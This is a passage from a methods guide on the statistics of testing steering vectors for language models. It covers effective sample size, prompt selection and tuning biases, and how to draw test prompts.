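The formula for the variance assumes that the prompts are independent. If the experimenter writes three questions and asks a language model for ten versions of each, the effects within a group will probably be similar, and the 30 prompts contain much less information than 30 unrelated ones. For groups of equal size $k$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between effects in the same group, the effective number of prompts is

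$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 30 prompts in 3 groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.8 within groups, the effective number of prompts is $30/8.2$, or about 3.7. Writing more versions of the same three questions would barely help, since the effective number can't exceed $3/0.8$, or 3.75. Writing 3 versions each of 10 questions also gives 30 prompts, but raises the effective number to about 11.5. If the correlation were zero, the effective number would be 30 with either grouping.

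The confidence interval is wider than you would calculate from the effective number of prompts, because three groups are too few to estimate well how much groups differ. With 30 independent prompts, the half-width is 0.37 standard deviations. With 3 groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.25, nearly as large as with only three prompts.

Grouping can make a large difference in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without adjusting for groups. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large, so each question counted for about a ninth of an independent one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

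To apply his adjustment to steering, let $d_{i,c}$ be the effect on prompt $i$ in group $c$. The standard error of the average effect is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c} - \bar d)(d_{j,c} - \bar d)}$$

where $i$ and $j$ both run over all prompts in the group. If the effects in a group all differ from the average in the same direction, the products are positive and the standard error grows. The calculation should use effects, not raw scores. Ten versions of a question might all get similar unsteered scores because the question itself draws candid answers, and this similarity cancels out when the experimenter subtracts the unsteered score. What matters is whether the steering effect is similar across the versions.

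This formula underestimates the standard error when there are few groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends a small-sample correction, citing simulations in which corrected standard errors did better than bootstrapping. With only three groups, it is simpler and safer to average the effects within each group and treat the three averages as the observations.

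### Prompts as a random sample

Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether to treat test items as a random sample. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised how researchers analysed language experiments. They typically compared people's responses to two lists of words and tested whether the difference would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. A few unusual words could therefore produce a highly significant difference that another list wouldn't reproduce, no matter how many people took part.

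Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny revived the argument for social psychology in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012). They showed that ignoring the variation between stimuli, such as photographs of faces, can produce far too many false positives, and recommended statistical models that treat both participants and stimuli as random samples. In 2014 they showed that with a fixed set of stimuli, statistical power levels off below 100% no matter how many participants are added.

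In steering experiments, the sampled answers correspond to participants and the prompts to stimuli. If the average effect is as large as its spread between prompts, a test on three prompts has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant average effect, even with unlimited answers per prompt.

Tal Yarkoni extended the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), pointing out that psychologists also generalise over tasks, places and research teams without including these in their statistics. In one of his examples, many laboratories tried to replicate the finding that describing a face makes it harder to recognise, but they all used the same video. The narrow confidence interval therefore applied to that video and not to faces in general. He thinks researchers should either vary the things they want to generalise over or make narrower claims.

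The second option is also the standard reply to Clark. If a claim is only about the tested items, variation between them isn't a source of error. In the steering example, the $\tau^2/n$ term disappears, and the standard error for 3 prompts with 100 pairs each falls from 0.59 to $\sqrt{4/300}$, or 0.12. The experiment then precisely measures the average effect on those three prompts. This would be the right calculation for a company whose product only ever uses those three prompts.

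In a middle case, the product uses 40 fixed prompts and the experimenter tests a random 30 of them. Only the other 10 are unknown, so the between-prompt part of the variance is multiplied by $1 - 30/40$. With $\tau = 1$ and negligible sampling noise, the standard error is 0.09 instead of 0.18.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the same distinction for language model evaluation. He treats questions and wordings as random because users will ask other questions in other words, and the choice of scoring models as fixed because researchers usually select them on purpose. He also cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that treats accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents as different quantities to estimate.

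Hardly anyone draws prompts at random from a real population, and Miller calls his population of questions hypothetical and unseen. This is a reason to doubt the standard error, but not a reason to leave out the variation between prompts. If experimenters choose convenient prompts, they add bias to the random error, so the standard error is a minimum for the total uncertainty. The claim that a vector "makes the model more candid" includes prompts that nobody has tested, so anyone who makes it has to account for how much prompts differ.

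### What multi-prompt evaluation found

Benchmark researchers have studied a related problem, because small changes in wording can alter a model's score. They usually use "prompt" to mean a template applied to every question in a dataset, so their results concern new wordings and instructions more than new questions.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, wanted to know how a model's score varies over 100 templates without paying for 100 complete tests. Their method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the combinations of template and question, spread evenly over both. It then estimates the rest with a model from educational testing:

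$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ describes how well template $i$ works and $\beta_j$ how difficult question $j$ is. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates with as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. The researchers estimate the whole distribution because different users care about different parts of it. The 5th percentile, for instance, approximates what someone with no skill at writing prompts would get.

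PromptEval reduces the number of evaluations needed for a given pool of templates, but it doesn't show whether 100 templates are enough to represent the rest. Its model also assumes that a good template helps equally on every question. The corresponding assumption for steering would be that a vector shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt, but it shifts them in the opposite direction on anti-steerable prompts.

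In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) consider a number of wordings sufficient if the average score is within 0.01 of the true average at least 90% of the time, and likewise for the variance. To find this number, they test one reference model on 100 random variations of the prompt and treat the resulting average and variance as the true values. They then draw smaller subsets and look for the smallest size that meets the criterion.

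They applied this to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The number depended on both the model and the benchmark. Scores for some models hardly changed with the wording, while for others the variance was as high as 0.0051, a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Under a bell-curve approximation, their criterion for the average requires

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times \text{variance}}{0.01^2}$$

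This gives about 8 wordings for the median variance (0.0003) among their 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and about 138 for the highest.

Their procedure can't return a number as high as 138, because the 100 variations also define the true value it compares subsets against. A subset of all 100 matches that value perfectly, and large subsets come close because they contain most of the same variations. With a variance of 0.0051, the procedure would return about 58. This limit matters little for stable models, but for sensitive ones the reference set needs to be much larger than the number of prompts being estimated.

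These numbers don't apply to steering, because each wording's score is an average over an entire benchmark (198 questions for GPQA-Diamond), which removes most of the variation between questions. The effect of steering on a single prompt varies far more. An experimenter can still use the same general approach by testing one vector on a large set of prompts, drawing subsets of different sizes, and checking how often a small subset would have led to the wrong conclusion. Lior and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many wordings as the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so a small model can be used to estimate how many wordings are enough for a larger one. This shortcut is untested for steering, and Tan and colleagues' results on spread are a reason for caution.

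More recent work disagrees about how much wording matters. Messing tested four wordings on MMLU and found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. His method therefore added new questions until it had used all 200, and only then added new wordings. At large budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using one wording throughout. In a safety benchmark, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of scoring model accounted for 43.8%.

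Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that changing the prompts used to compute a direction can reverse its trend with model size. He studied directions meant to reveal whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers compute these much as they compute steering vectors, by contrasting prompts that announce a test with ordinary ones. He combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, always around the same task text, and scored how well each of the 36 directions separated new examples. Across four Qwen2.5 models, this score correlated positively with model size for 21 directions and negatively for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fell within the range he found.

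Noël then calculated how reliably such scores distinguish between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Messing measured an overall average, which depends more on the questions than on their wording. Noël compared models, and the wording changed which model came out ahead. His 36 combinations were also deliberately varied, so they may overstate the differences that researchers' usual choices would produce. For steering, the relevant sample size is the number of whatever the claim generalises over. A claim about one fixed vector needs many test prompts, and a claim that a recipe for making vectors works also needs several sets of extraction prompts.

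Scoring errors also limit how much adding prompts can help. If a language model grades the answers and gives steered text higher scores for its style, that bias affects every prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that this part of the error shrinks only with more judges, not with more items. In Messing's safety benchmark, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

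### When to stop adding prompts

The numbers in this section assume that the experimenter chooses the sample size in advance. Adding prompts until the result becomes significant makes false positives more likely. If an experimenter tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, a vector with no average effect will appear to work (or to backfire) about 14% of the time. A simple remedy is to set the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% threshold among them, so that each of five tests uses the 1% level.

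It is safer to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* suggests sampling answers to each prompt only until the estimated failure rate reaches a chosen tolerance. The same rule works for the number of prompts if the experimenter also sets a minimum, such as 30. Without a minimum, the test could end too early if steering happens to have similar effects on the first few prompts, making the interval look narrow.

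## How can the choice of prompts bias the result?

The choice of prompts can make a useless steering vector look reliable. Suppose steering raises or lowers each score at random, with equal probability. An experimenter who tries ten prompts has about a 94.5% chance of finding at least three that improve, and can then report only those three as 3/3. An experimenter who keeps the same three prompts but tries ten unrelated settings has about a 74% chance of finding at least one that gives 3/3. Both can happen without any intent to deceive. Bias can also enter before the test, through prompts that happen to suit the vector, and after it, through outputs that the experimenter leaves out. Testing more prompts doesn't fix most of these problems, because the sample sizes in the previous section account only for random error.

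### Choosing prompts after seeing the results

When each of ten prompts is equally likely to improve or get worse, there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. In 56 of them, fewer than three prompts improve. The chance of having at least three improvements to report is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{2^{10}} = \frac{968}{1024} \approx 0.945$$

With five prompts to choose from, the chance is 50%, and with 20 it is over 99.9%.

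With this kind of selection, a 3/3 result is very weak evidence that the vector works. A vector that helps on 70% of prompts will give at least three improvements out of ten 99.8% of the time, which is hardly more often than the useless vector does. Without selection, the good vector is 2.7 times as likely as the useless one to get 3/3 (34% against 12.5%). Selection also inflates the size of the effect. If the true effects are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the best three of ten average about +2.1.

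Experimenters commonly try a prompt, see it fail, decide that the question was badly worded, and replace it. They rarely run ten prompts and hide seven. If a useless vector has a 50% chance of appearing to work on each prompt, allowing one replacement raises its chance of three successes from 12.5% to 31%. An experimenter who keeps replacing failures will eventually get three successes, after six prompts on average. The failed prompts may really have been badly worded, but replacing them still biases the result because the experimenter doesn't check the successful prompts for similar faults.

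An experimenter can illustrate an effect with the clearest examples if they also report how many prompts they tested and how many showed the effect. A reader who knows that steering improved the output on three of ten prompts won't be misled by seeing only those three.

The choice of prompts can change which model ranks first in a comparison. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, showed this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared to find similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction that describes the task. The study tested six models on 11 tasks, with about 40 instructions per task. By giving one model its best instruction for each task and the others their worst, they could put any of the six in first place, including the one that normally came last. They call this an upper bound, since nobody who submits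 a model to a public leaderboard controls the instructions for its rivals. However, the author of a paper that compares several methods can choose the prompts for all of them.

In a more ordinary case, a developer picks the best instruction for their own model while the others keep their defaults. This moved bge-large from fifth place to third. The result is fragile, because when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen resampled the tasks and instructions, bge-large's average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90, and the model it had overtaken stayed ahead on average. Two smaller models from the same family gained about one place each, and the top three gained nothing. Some of the gains may be legitimate, because the family's default was a search instruction even on tasks like classifying film reviews, and a better instruction partly corrected that.

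Most models' official scores were above their median score across all the instructions. You would expect this if developers report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this can happen without any intent to cheat.

None of these experiments involved steering, so the sizes of their effects don't apply to it. But each score was an average over a whole dataset, which varies less than the effect of steering on one prompt. An experimenter who picks three questions out of ten can therefore probably skew the result even more.

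### Tuning on the prompts you report

An experimenter can also keep the prompts fixed and search for settings that work on them. A useless vector gets 3/3 at any one setting with probability 1/8. If the results at $K$ settings are independent, the chance that at least one setting gives 3/3 is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{K}$$

This is 74% for ten settings and 93% for 20. A search over five layers and four strengths already makes 20.

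Real settings are correlated, because a strength of 1.2 usually does much the same as a strength of 1.0. If all the settings had identical effects, trying more of them would leave the chance of a false 3/3 at 12.5%. For cases between identical and independent, suppose the effects on each prompt follow a bell curve with an average of zero, and any two settings have the same correlation. With ten settings, the chance of finding a 3/3 is about 51% if the correlation is 0.5, and roughly 28% if it is 0.9. Even 28% is more than double the chance with one setting, and is about the same as the chance with two and a half independent settings.

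*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gives some idea of how results at different settings are related. It tested 31 layers at three strengths, with 100 requests for each of the 93 combinations. Layers 11 to 13 all responded strongly, and the highest strength worked best there. From layer 16 onwards, the highest strength often did no better than the lowest, and from layer 19 it was sometimes worse. The 93 combinations therefore amount to far fewer than 93 independent tries, but searching across distant layers gives an experimenter more independent tries than adjusting only the strength.

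Allowing both positive and negative strengths gives a useless vector two chances to pass. If reversing the vector reverses its effect, a useless vector will appear to work on all three prompts in one direction or the other 25% of the time, slightly more often than with two independent settings. Someone who flips the sign after seeing the results should count this as a second try.

Tuning also inflates the average effect. If the settings are all equally good, the best-looking one exceeds the true average by about

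$$\text{bias} = c_K\,\tau\,\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $\tau$ the between-prompt spread, $r$ the correlation between settings, and $c_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten settings, 1.70 for 14 and 1.87 for 20). This ignores sampling noise, which would add to the bias. With three prompts, a spread of 2 and ten settings with a correlation of 0.5, the bias is about 1.3 points. With 100 prompts it is about 0.2. Unlike most of the biases in this section, this one does shrink as the experimenter adds prompts.

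That matters for judging SteerScope, the evaluation suite whose language test appeared earlier. For each method, Yang and colleagues choose the steering strength, usually from 14 options, that has the highest overall score on the full set of English evaluation prompts. They acknowledge that this "may introduce some optimism", but note that they keep the same strength when testing other languages and smaller training sets, and don't use any results from those tests to choose it.

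Choosing the best of the 14 strengths probably inflates the scores very little, because each score is an average over 500 concepts with ten prompts each. Even if the strengths were independent and the scores varied as much between concepts as the 0-to-2 scale permits, the formula would give a bias of less than 0.08 points. This bias also can't explain the main finding, that no activation-steering method beat a written prompt on the trade-off between the intended effect and side effects. The written prompt has only one setting, so any benefit from tuning goes to the steering methods. The choice of strength could bias the language test slightly more, because a strength that suits English may not suit Korean. The methods would then seem to transfer less well than they could.

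Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use separate prompts for tuning and testing in *AxBench*, a widely used steering benchmark. For each concept, they draw ten instructions at random from Alpaca-Eval, a general collection, and generate answers at 14 steering strengths. They choose the best strength using five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

With so few prompts, it is essential to choose the steering strength on one set and test it on another. If scores had a spread of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.5 between strengths, choosing and testing on the same five instructions would add about 0.27 points to a useless method's score. For comparison, the difference-of-averages vector, the standard recipe, averaged 0.239 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

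The split keeps the scores fair, but a strength chosen using only five instructions is often the wrong one, so the method may score well below what it could with a better choice. Averaging over 500 concepts makes the overall score fairly precise, but the score for any single concept still depends on five test prompts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the data more efficiently because every instruction serves for both tuning and testing, though never in the same round. For each direction, they draw 20 instructions and divide them into four groups of five. They choose the steering strength on three groups, measure the result on the fourth, and rotate until each group has served as the test. They repeat this ten times with different groupings. The repetition reduces the noise from how the instructions are grouped, but the 40 rounds still use only 20 instructions, so they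 add no new evidence about other prompts.

Jørgensen and Hansen also had to tune their method for finding directions. They tuned it on layer 32 and on posts from seven web forums, then also tested it on layer 17 and four other forums. These extra tests guard against fitting the method to one layer or subject. Splitting the test prompts would miss this problem, because it can occur even if the experimenter never uses the test prompts to choose a strength.

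Other recent studies differ in how carefully they handle tuning:

| Study | How it chooses settings | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) | Its main text reports the maximum over all tested layers and strengths, with ten questions and one answer per question | The maximum is biased upwards, while the unsteered baseline has no such advantage |
| *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) | It splits the questions into halves, chooses the strength on one and then locks it, because choosing on test data "would inflate the results" | Between 12% and 15% of the test questions also influenced the strength |
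| *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) | It sets its thresholds in advance and lists the held-out results beside those from development | Probably little; for example, its measure of how selectively prompting works stayed within a tenth of a point of the development values |

Taking a maximum, as *Behavioral Couplings* does, is a reasonable way to look for a setting that might work. To show that it does work, the experimenter has to test that setting on new questions. The overlap in *Playing Devil's Advocate* is probably harmless, because the researchers tuned only one number per vector and most of the test questions were new.

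The study of ethical frameworks takes the most precautions against this bias. The researchers repeated one configuration on new panels of 8 and 16 situations, which they selected by a rule fixed beforehand, and wrote down three predictions before generating each set of answers. This prevents experimenters from adjusting the settings or the predictions to fit the results, although they can still be wrong about which situations matter.

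### Prompts that resemble the extraction prompts

Testing a vector on the prompts used to compute it is a mistake, and it matters more when there were fewer prompts. A contrastive vector is an average over its extraction questions, so each question has little influence if there are 250 of them, but noticeably shifts the vector towards itself if there are only five.

Braun's measurements make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. In the most steerable datasets, a typical question's difference had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the final vector, which implies an average similarity of about 0.25 between the differences from two separate questions. For the least steerable datasets, the first figure was below 0.25, so the second is at most about 0.06. If all the differences have the same length, the expected similarity to the vector is:

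| Behaviour | Extraction questions | An extraction question | A new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most steerable | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most steerable | 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Least steerable | 250 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Least steerable | 5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

For a behaviour that is hard to steer, a vector built from five questions aligns about four times as well with those five as with new ones. In Braun's datasets, better alignment tended to go with a stronger steering effect, though the two aren't the same. Testing a vector on the few examples used to build it could therefore show a clear effect that hardly exists on other prompts.

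The prompts used to test a steering vector can still resemble the ones used to build it. If a language model writes 1,000 questions about one attitude, some will probably be near-copies of each other, and a random split then puts near-copies in both sets. The prompts may also share a format that accounts for part of the vector's effect.

There is only weak evidence that a looser resemblance between extraction and test prompts inflates results. On Braun's plain test questions, vectors from similar plain questions did no better than the other kinds, and the source of a vector also mattered little in the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness. Resemblance probably matters most when there are few extraction prompts or the test prompts are close copies of them. In other cases, the main problem with testing on similar prompts is that the results are weak evidence about different ones.

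### Prompts that suit the vector or leave no room to improve

A steering vector may work best on prompts that already suit its theme. The LessWrong post *experiments in evaluating steering vectors* tests this with GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and vectors meant to make the model talk about weddings. A larger model, GPT-3, scored each completion by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the text mentioned weddings. Vectors that fitted the context of the prompt generally scored higher. The third-ranked vector did very well on the first prompt but not on the last, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the ranking.

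One prompt began with a sentence praising science as an antidote to superstition. With a vector made from the phrase "I talk about weddings constantly", all three completions shown in the post were still about science or human nature. The author then added the three best vectors together, each at a third of its strength, and all three completions shown for this combination turned to weddings. The combined vector also scored higher overall than any of its parts. The post doesn't mention using new prompts for this comparison, so part of the higher score may come from selecting the best vectors on the same prompts. A commenter worried that the new completions no longer followed from the original sentence about science.

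The wedding experiment is small and uses an old model, but the same bias is plausible in newer models because a prompt limits which continuations make sense. A steering vector for weddings is unlikely to have the same effect on a question about flowers as on a request to fix some code. AxBench avoids favouring the vector by drawing instructions at random, regardless of the concept. This makes it a harder test than one with prompts written to suit the vector, and it may be too hard if the vector's intended users only ask about events.

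A claim about a steering vector doesn't have to cover every prompt. If a company wants its wedding-planning chatbot to sound more enthusiastic, questions about weddings are the right test. Bias arises when someone tests the vector only on wedding questions and then claims that it works in general.

The unsteered score matters too. Suppose that steering adds 1 to the log-odds of the desired answer on every prompt. The change in probability then depends on where the model started:

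| Probability without steering | Probability with steering | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

An experimenter who chooses questions where the model shows the behaviour roughly half the time will report a gain about seven times as large as one who chooses questions where the model nearly always shows it. Both results are correct, but they apply to different prompts.

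Choosing prompts with low unsteered scores, to leave room for improvement, can introduce another bias. Suppose the experimenter samples one unsteered answer per prompt and keeps the prompts with the lowest scores. Some of those answers scored low only by bad luck, and a second answer would tend to score higher with or without steering. If every prompt has a true score of 5 and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 2, the lower half of the answers will average about 3.4. New answers to those prompts, generated with a steering vector that has no effect, will average about 5, which looks like a gain of 1.6 points. This is regression to the mean. To avoid it, the experimenter can choose the prompts using one set of unsteered answers, then compare the steered answers with a new unsteered set.

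### Answer formats that favour one option

Multiple-choice tests can credit a vector with a change in behaviour when it has only made the model prefer a letter or a word, as in the steerability bias that Tan and colleagues found. The choice of prompts determines how much this matters. In the earlier example, steering shifted the score by $b$ towards the behaviour and by $c$ towards "Yes". If "Yes" shows the behaviour on a share $q$ of the questions, the average effect is

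$$b + c\,(2q - 1)$$

With a balanced set, $q$ is 1/2 and the second term disappears. If $b = 0$ and $c = 2$, the vector has no effect on the behaviour, yet its average effect on a set with 80% "Yes" questions is +1.2. If a test used only three "Yes" questions, all three would show a positive effect. Three questions drawn at random from a balanced set will all be "Yes" questions about one time in eight. Someone who writes their own three could easily end up with only "Yes" questions every time, because it is natural to phrase a question so that "Yes" displays the trait.

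Steering tests still commonly use multiple-choice questions. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses them to test six models on eight behaviours, including sycophancy and power-seeking, and to measure the models' general abilities. *Playing Devil's Advocate* presents each question with the options in both orders and keeps the two versions together when it splits the data. Averaging over the two orders cancels a simple preference for one position, but not a preference for "Yes".

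Scoring can also exaggerate how much the wording of a prompt matters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, without having it write an answer. Hua and colleagues compared this method with letting the model answer freely and having another language model judge whether the answer matched the correct one.

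The difference was large for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, and the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation and 12 templates; 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a harder science benchmark, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models.

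On mathematics questions, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the ranking was about as stable with strict rules as with the judge. The unstable results came from scoring methods that failed to recognise correct answers written in an unexpected form.

This is compatible with the embedding study. The explanation from *Flaw or Artifact?* can't account for the changes that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found, because an embedding model doesn't write an answer that a scoring program could misread.

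Scoring by answer probabilities could account for part of the variation in steering effects, because the studies that found many anti-steerable prompts (prompts where steering has the opposite of the intended effect) also used such scores. The steered and unsteered runs share a template, so an error that is the same in both cancels out, but an error that changes when the steering vector is added would remain. Until someone measures the effects on the same questions using both answer probabilities and free-text answers, we won't know how many of the reversals would also appear in free text.

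Even in *Flaw or Artifact?*, the wording of a prompt sometimes changed whether the model answered a single question correctly. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, in all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, though its average accuracy hardly changed. A steering test with three prompts is much more sensitive to such changes than a benchmark with hundreds of questions. The paper's judge also had an easier task than most graders in steering experiments, because it could compare each answer with a known correct one, which isn't possible when grading a trait such as candour.

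### Dropping incoherent outputs

Strong steering can make a model produce repetitive or meaningless text. Removing these outputs before calculating the effect hides some of the harm steering causes, because it leaves only the prompts on which the steered model stayed coherent.

Suppose the unsteered answers to ten prompts each score 4 for candour. With steering, six answers are coherent and score 6, while the other four are gibberish and score 0. If the gibberish is excluded, steering raises the score on all six remaining prompts, by an average of 2. Across all ten prompts, it lowers the score by an average of 0.4. If the experimenter drops the four gibberish answers but keeps the unsteered answers to the same prompts, the steered and unsteered averages cover different sets of prompts.

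Keeping every output can mislead in the other direction. For AxBench's concept score, the judge is told to ignore grammar and coherence, so an answer that repeated the word "wedding" fifty times could get full marks. Wu and colleagues address this with a combined score, later adopted by SteerScope, that also counts relevance and fluency. An answer with 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency gets 1.5 overall. Gibberish stays in the sample but gets zero, which lowers the average.

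If the judge mistakenly gives a good answer a zero on one score, the combined score is also zero. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that the judge had given a concept score of zero even though they were close to the target concept or matched it completely. A combined score also hides why steering failed, since a zero can mean that steering had no effect or that it had far too much. Reporting the separate scores as well shows the reason.

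*Playing Devil's Advocate* marks a condition as degraded when steering appears to have broken the model, but doesn't use that mark to choose the steering strength. This keeps the failures visible and in the count. In the candour example, the experimenter could report that steering gave a coherent and more candid answer on six prompts out of ten.

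## How should test prompts be picked?

The safest way to pick test prompts is to draw them at random from a written list that covers the kinds of prompts the claim is about. The experimenter states the claim, builds the list, and removes any prompts that overlap with those used for extraction or tuning. The experimenter then divides the rest into groups where steering may work differently and draws at random from each group. The vector, layer, strength and scoring method are also fixed before the run. Someone who can test only three to five prompts should make them as different from each other as possible and make a narrower claim.

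### The claim and the list of candidates

The claim "the vector makes the model concise" doesn't specify which requests it covers. The textbook chapter *Sampling* criticizes psychology papers for the same omission. Their titles are worded as if one thing promotes another in general, and the papers rarely discuss for whom it does.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) makes claims more specific by stating which factors are fixed and which are random. In one example, language models solve puzzles whose pieces start in different positions. The number of worked examples in the prompt is fixed and the starting position is random, so the conclusion covers other positions but not other numbers of worked examples. In a steering test, the model, vector, layer and strength are normally fixed and the prompts are random. The system message can be either. If every test prompt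 has the same system message, the result applies only to that message.

Candidate prompts can come from logs of real requests, existing datasets or a language model. Logs are the best source for a claim about users. Datasets are easier to get and share, and generated prompts can fill gaps, such as requests that are rare in the logs but important.

Researchers disagree about whether prompts should be tailored to the behaviour being steered. AxBench draws them from a general collection. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) treats this as a shortcoming and builds a separate evaluation set for each behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) matches prompts to concepts only broadly, taking ten instructions per concept from a dataset of the same general type, such as mathematics problems for a mathematical concept. A general set is the right choice if steering will stay on for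 every request, and a tailored set is better if an operator will turn it on only where it is relevant.

J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, advises survey teams to record certain details about each person they might sample, so that they can confirm the person belongs to the target population and later divide the list into groups. For prompts, these details are the source, language, topic and required answer format, and whether the user asks for the behaviour being steered or its opposite.

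### Removing overlap

Exact copies of extraction and tuning prompts are easy to find by computer. For near-copies, Faghih and colleagues provide a simple measure, which they used to discard rewordings that hardly differed from the original question:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words in common}}{\text{words in the shorter text}}$$

They discarded any prompt whose word overlap with another was above 0.8. "Why does bread rise?" and "Why does bread rise in the oven?" have an overlap of 1, so they would discard one. But "What makes dough puff up?" has an overlap of zero with the first question, although it asks nearly the same thing. Word overlap is therefore only a first pass, and with a few dozen test prompts, reading the closest matches is feasible.

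Two sets can also have no prompts in common and still come from the same narrow source. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) keeps its extraction and evaluation prompts separate, but acknowledges that they are tightly controlled and leaves a broader range to future work. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers computed a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts that contrasted open outcomes, such as a loss on paper, with settled ones. They then tested this fixed direction on their own held-out prompts and on 40 more pairs written by the language model DeepSeek. A direction that depends on the phrasing of the original prompts is more likely to fail on prompts from a new author than on held-out prompts from the same source.

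### Dividing the list and drawing from it

The features most likely to change the effect are the topic, how strongly the model already shows the behaviour, whether the prompt asks for or against it, and the answer format. Grouping prompts by all four isn't practical, because four topics, three levels of baseline behaviour, three kinds of instruction and two formats make 72 groups, too many for 40 prompts to fill. Grouping by one or two is enough, since the random draw will spread the others roughly evenly. Grouping by baseline behaviour requires a set of unsteered answers separate from those used to measure the effect, because regression to the mean would otherwise distort the results for each group.

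Drawing within groups (stratified sampling) can also make the estimate more precise. The variance of the effect between prompts is the sum of a part within groups, $\tau_W^2$, and a part between them, $\tau_B^2$. If each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population, then, ignoring sampling noise,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{random}} = \frac{\tau_W^2 + \tau_B^2}{n}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{stratified}} = \frac{\tau_W^2}{n}$$

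If the groups account for a quarter of the variance, 30 stratified prompts are as good as 40 random ones. The gain is usually modest because prompts in the same group still differ. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) steered a small model towards 100 concepts, with ten prompts each, and found that scores varied more between prompts for the same concept than between the concepts' averages. So one or two prompts are too few to represent a group.

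The experimenter shuffles each group with a random number generator and takes the prompts from the top. Anyone with the same program, list and seed (the number the generator starts from) can reproduce the order. The experimenter has to choose the seed before seeing any results, because trying several seeds and keeping the best draw is another way of choosing prompts by their results. If a prompt turns out to be unusable, the next one in the shuffled order replaces it. The experimenter needs to write down the reasons for dropping a prompt, such as a missing attachment, beforehand.

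The last step before the run is to write down the vector, layer, strength, token positions, number of answers per prompt, grader's instructions and smallest effect that would matter. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares vectors made from activations at different places in the text, shows one way to choose the settings. The researchers randomly split their questions into validation and test sets five times, and each time chose the layers and strength using only the validation questions. On the test questions, vectors from the end of the prompt still scored 0.198 higher than vectors averaged over the answer on the paper's measure of success for the Llama model (uncertainty interval 0.147 to 0.249), so the advantage didn't come from tuning on the test questions.

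### Random, stratified, varied and worst-case prompts

| Selection | How the experimenter chooses | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every prompt on the list has the same chance | The average effect and the share of prompts that improve, over the whole list |
| Stratified | At random within each group | The same, after weighting the groups, and also a result for each group |
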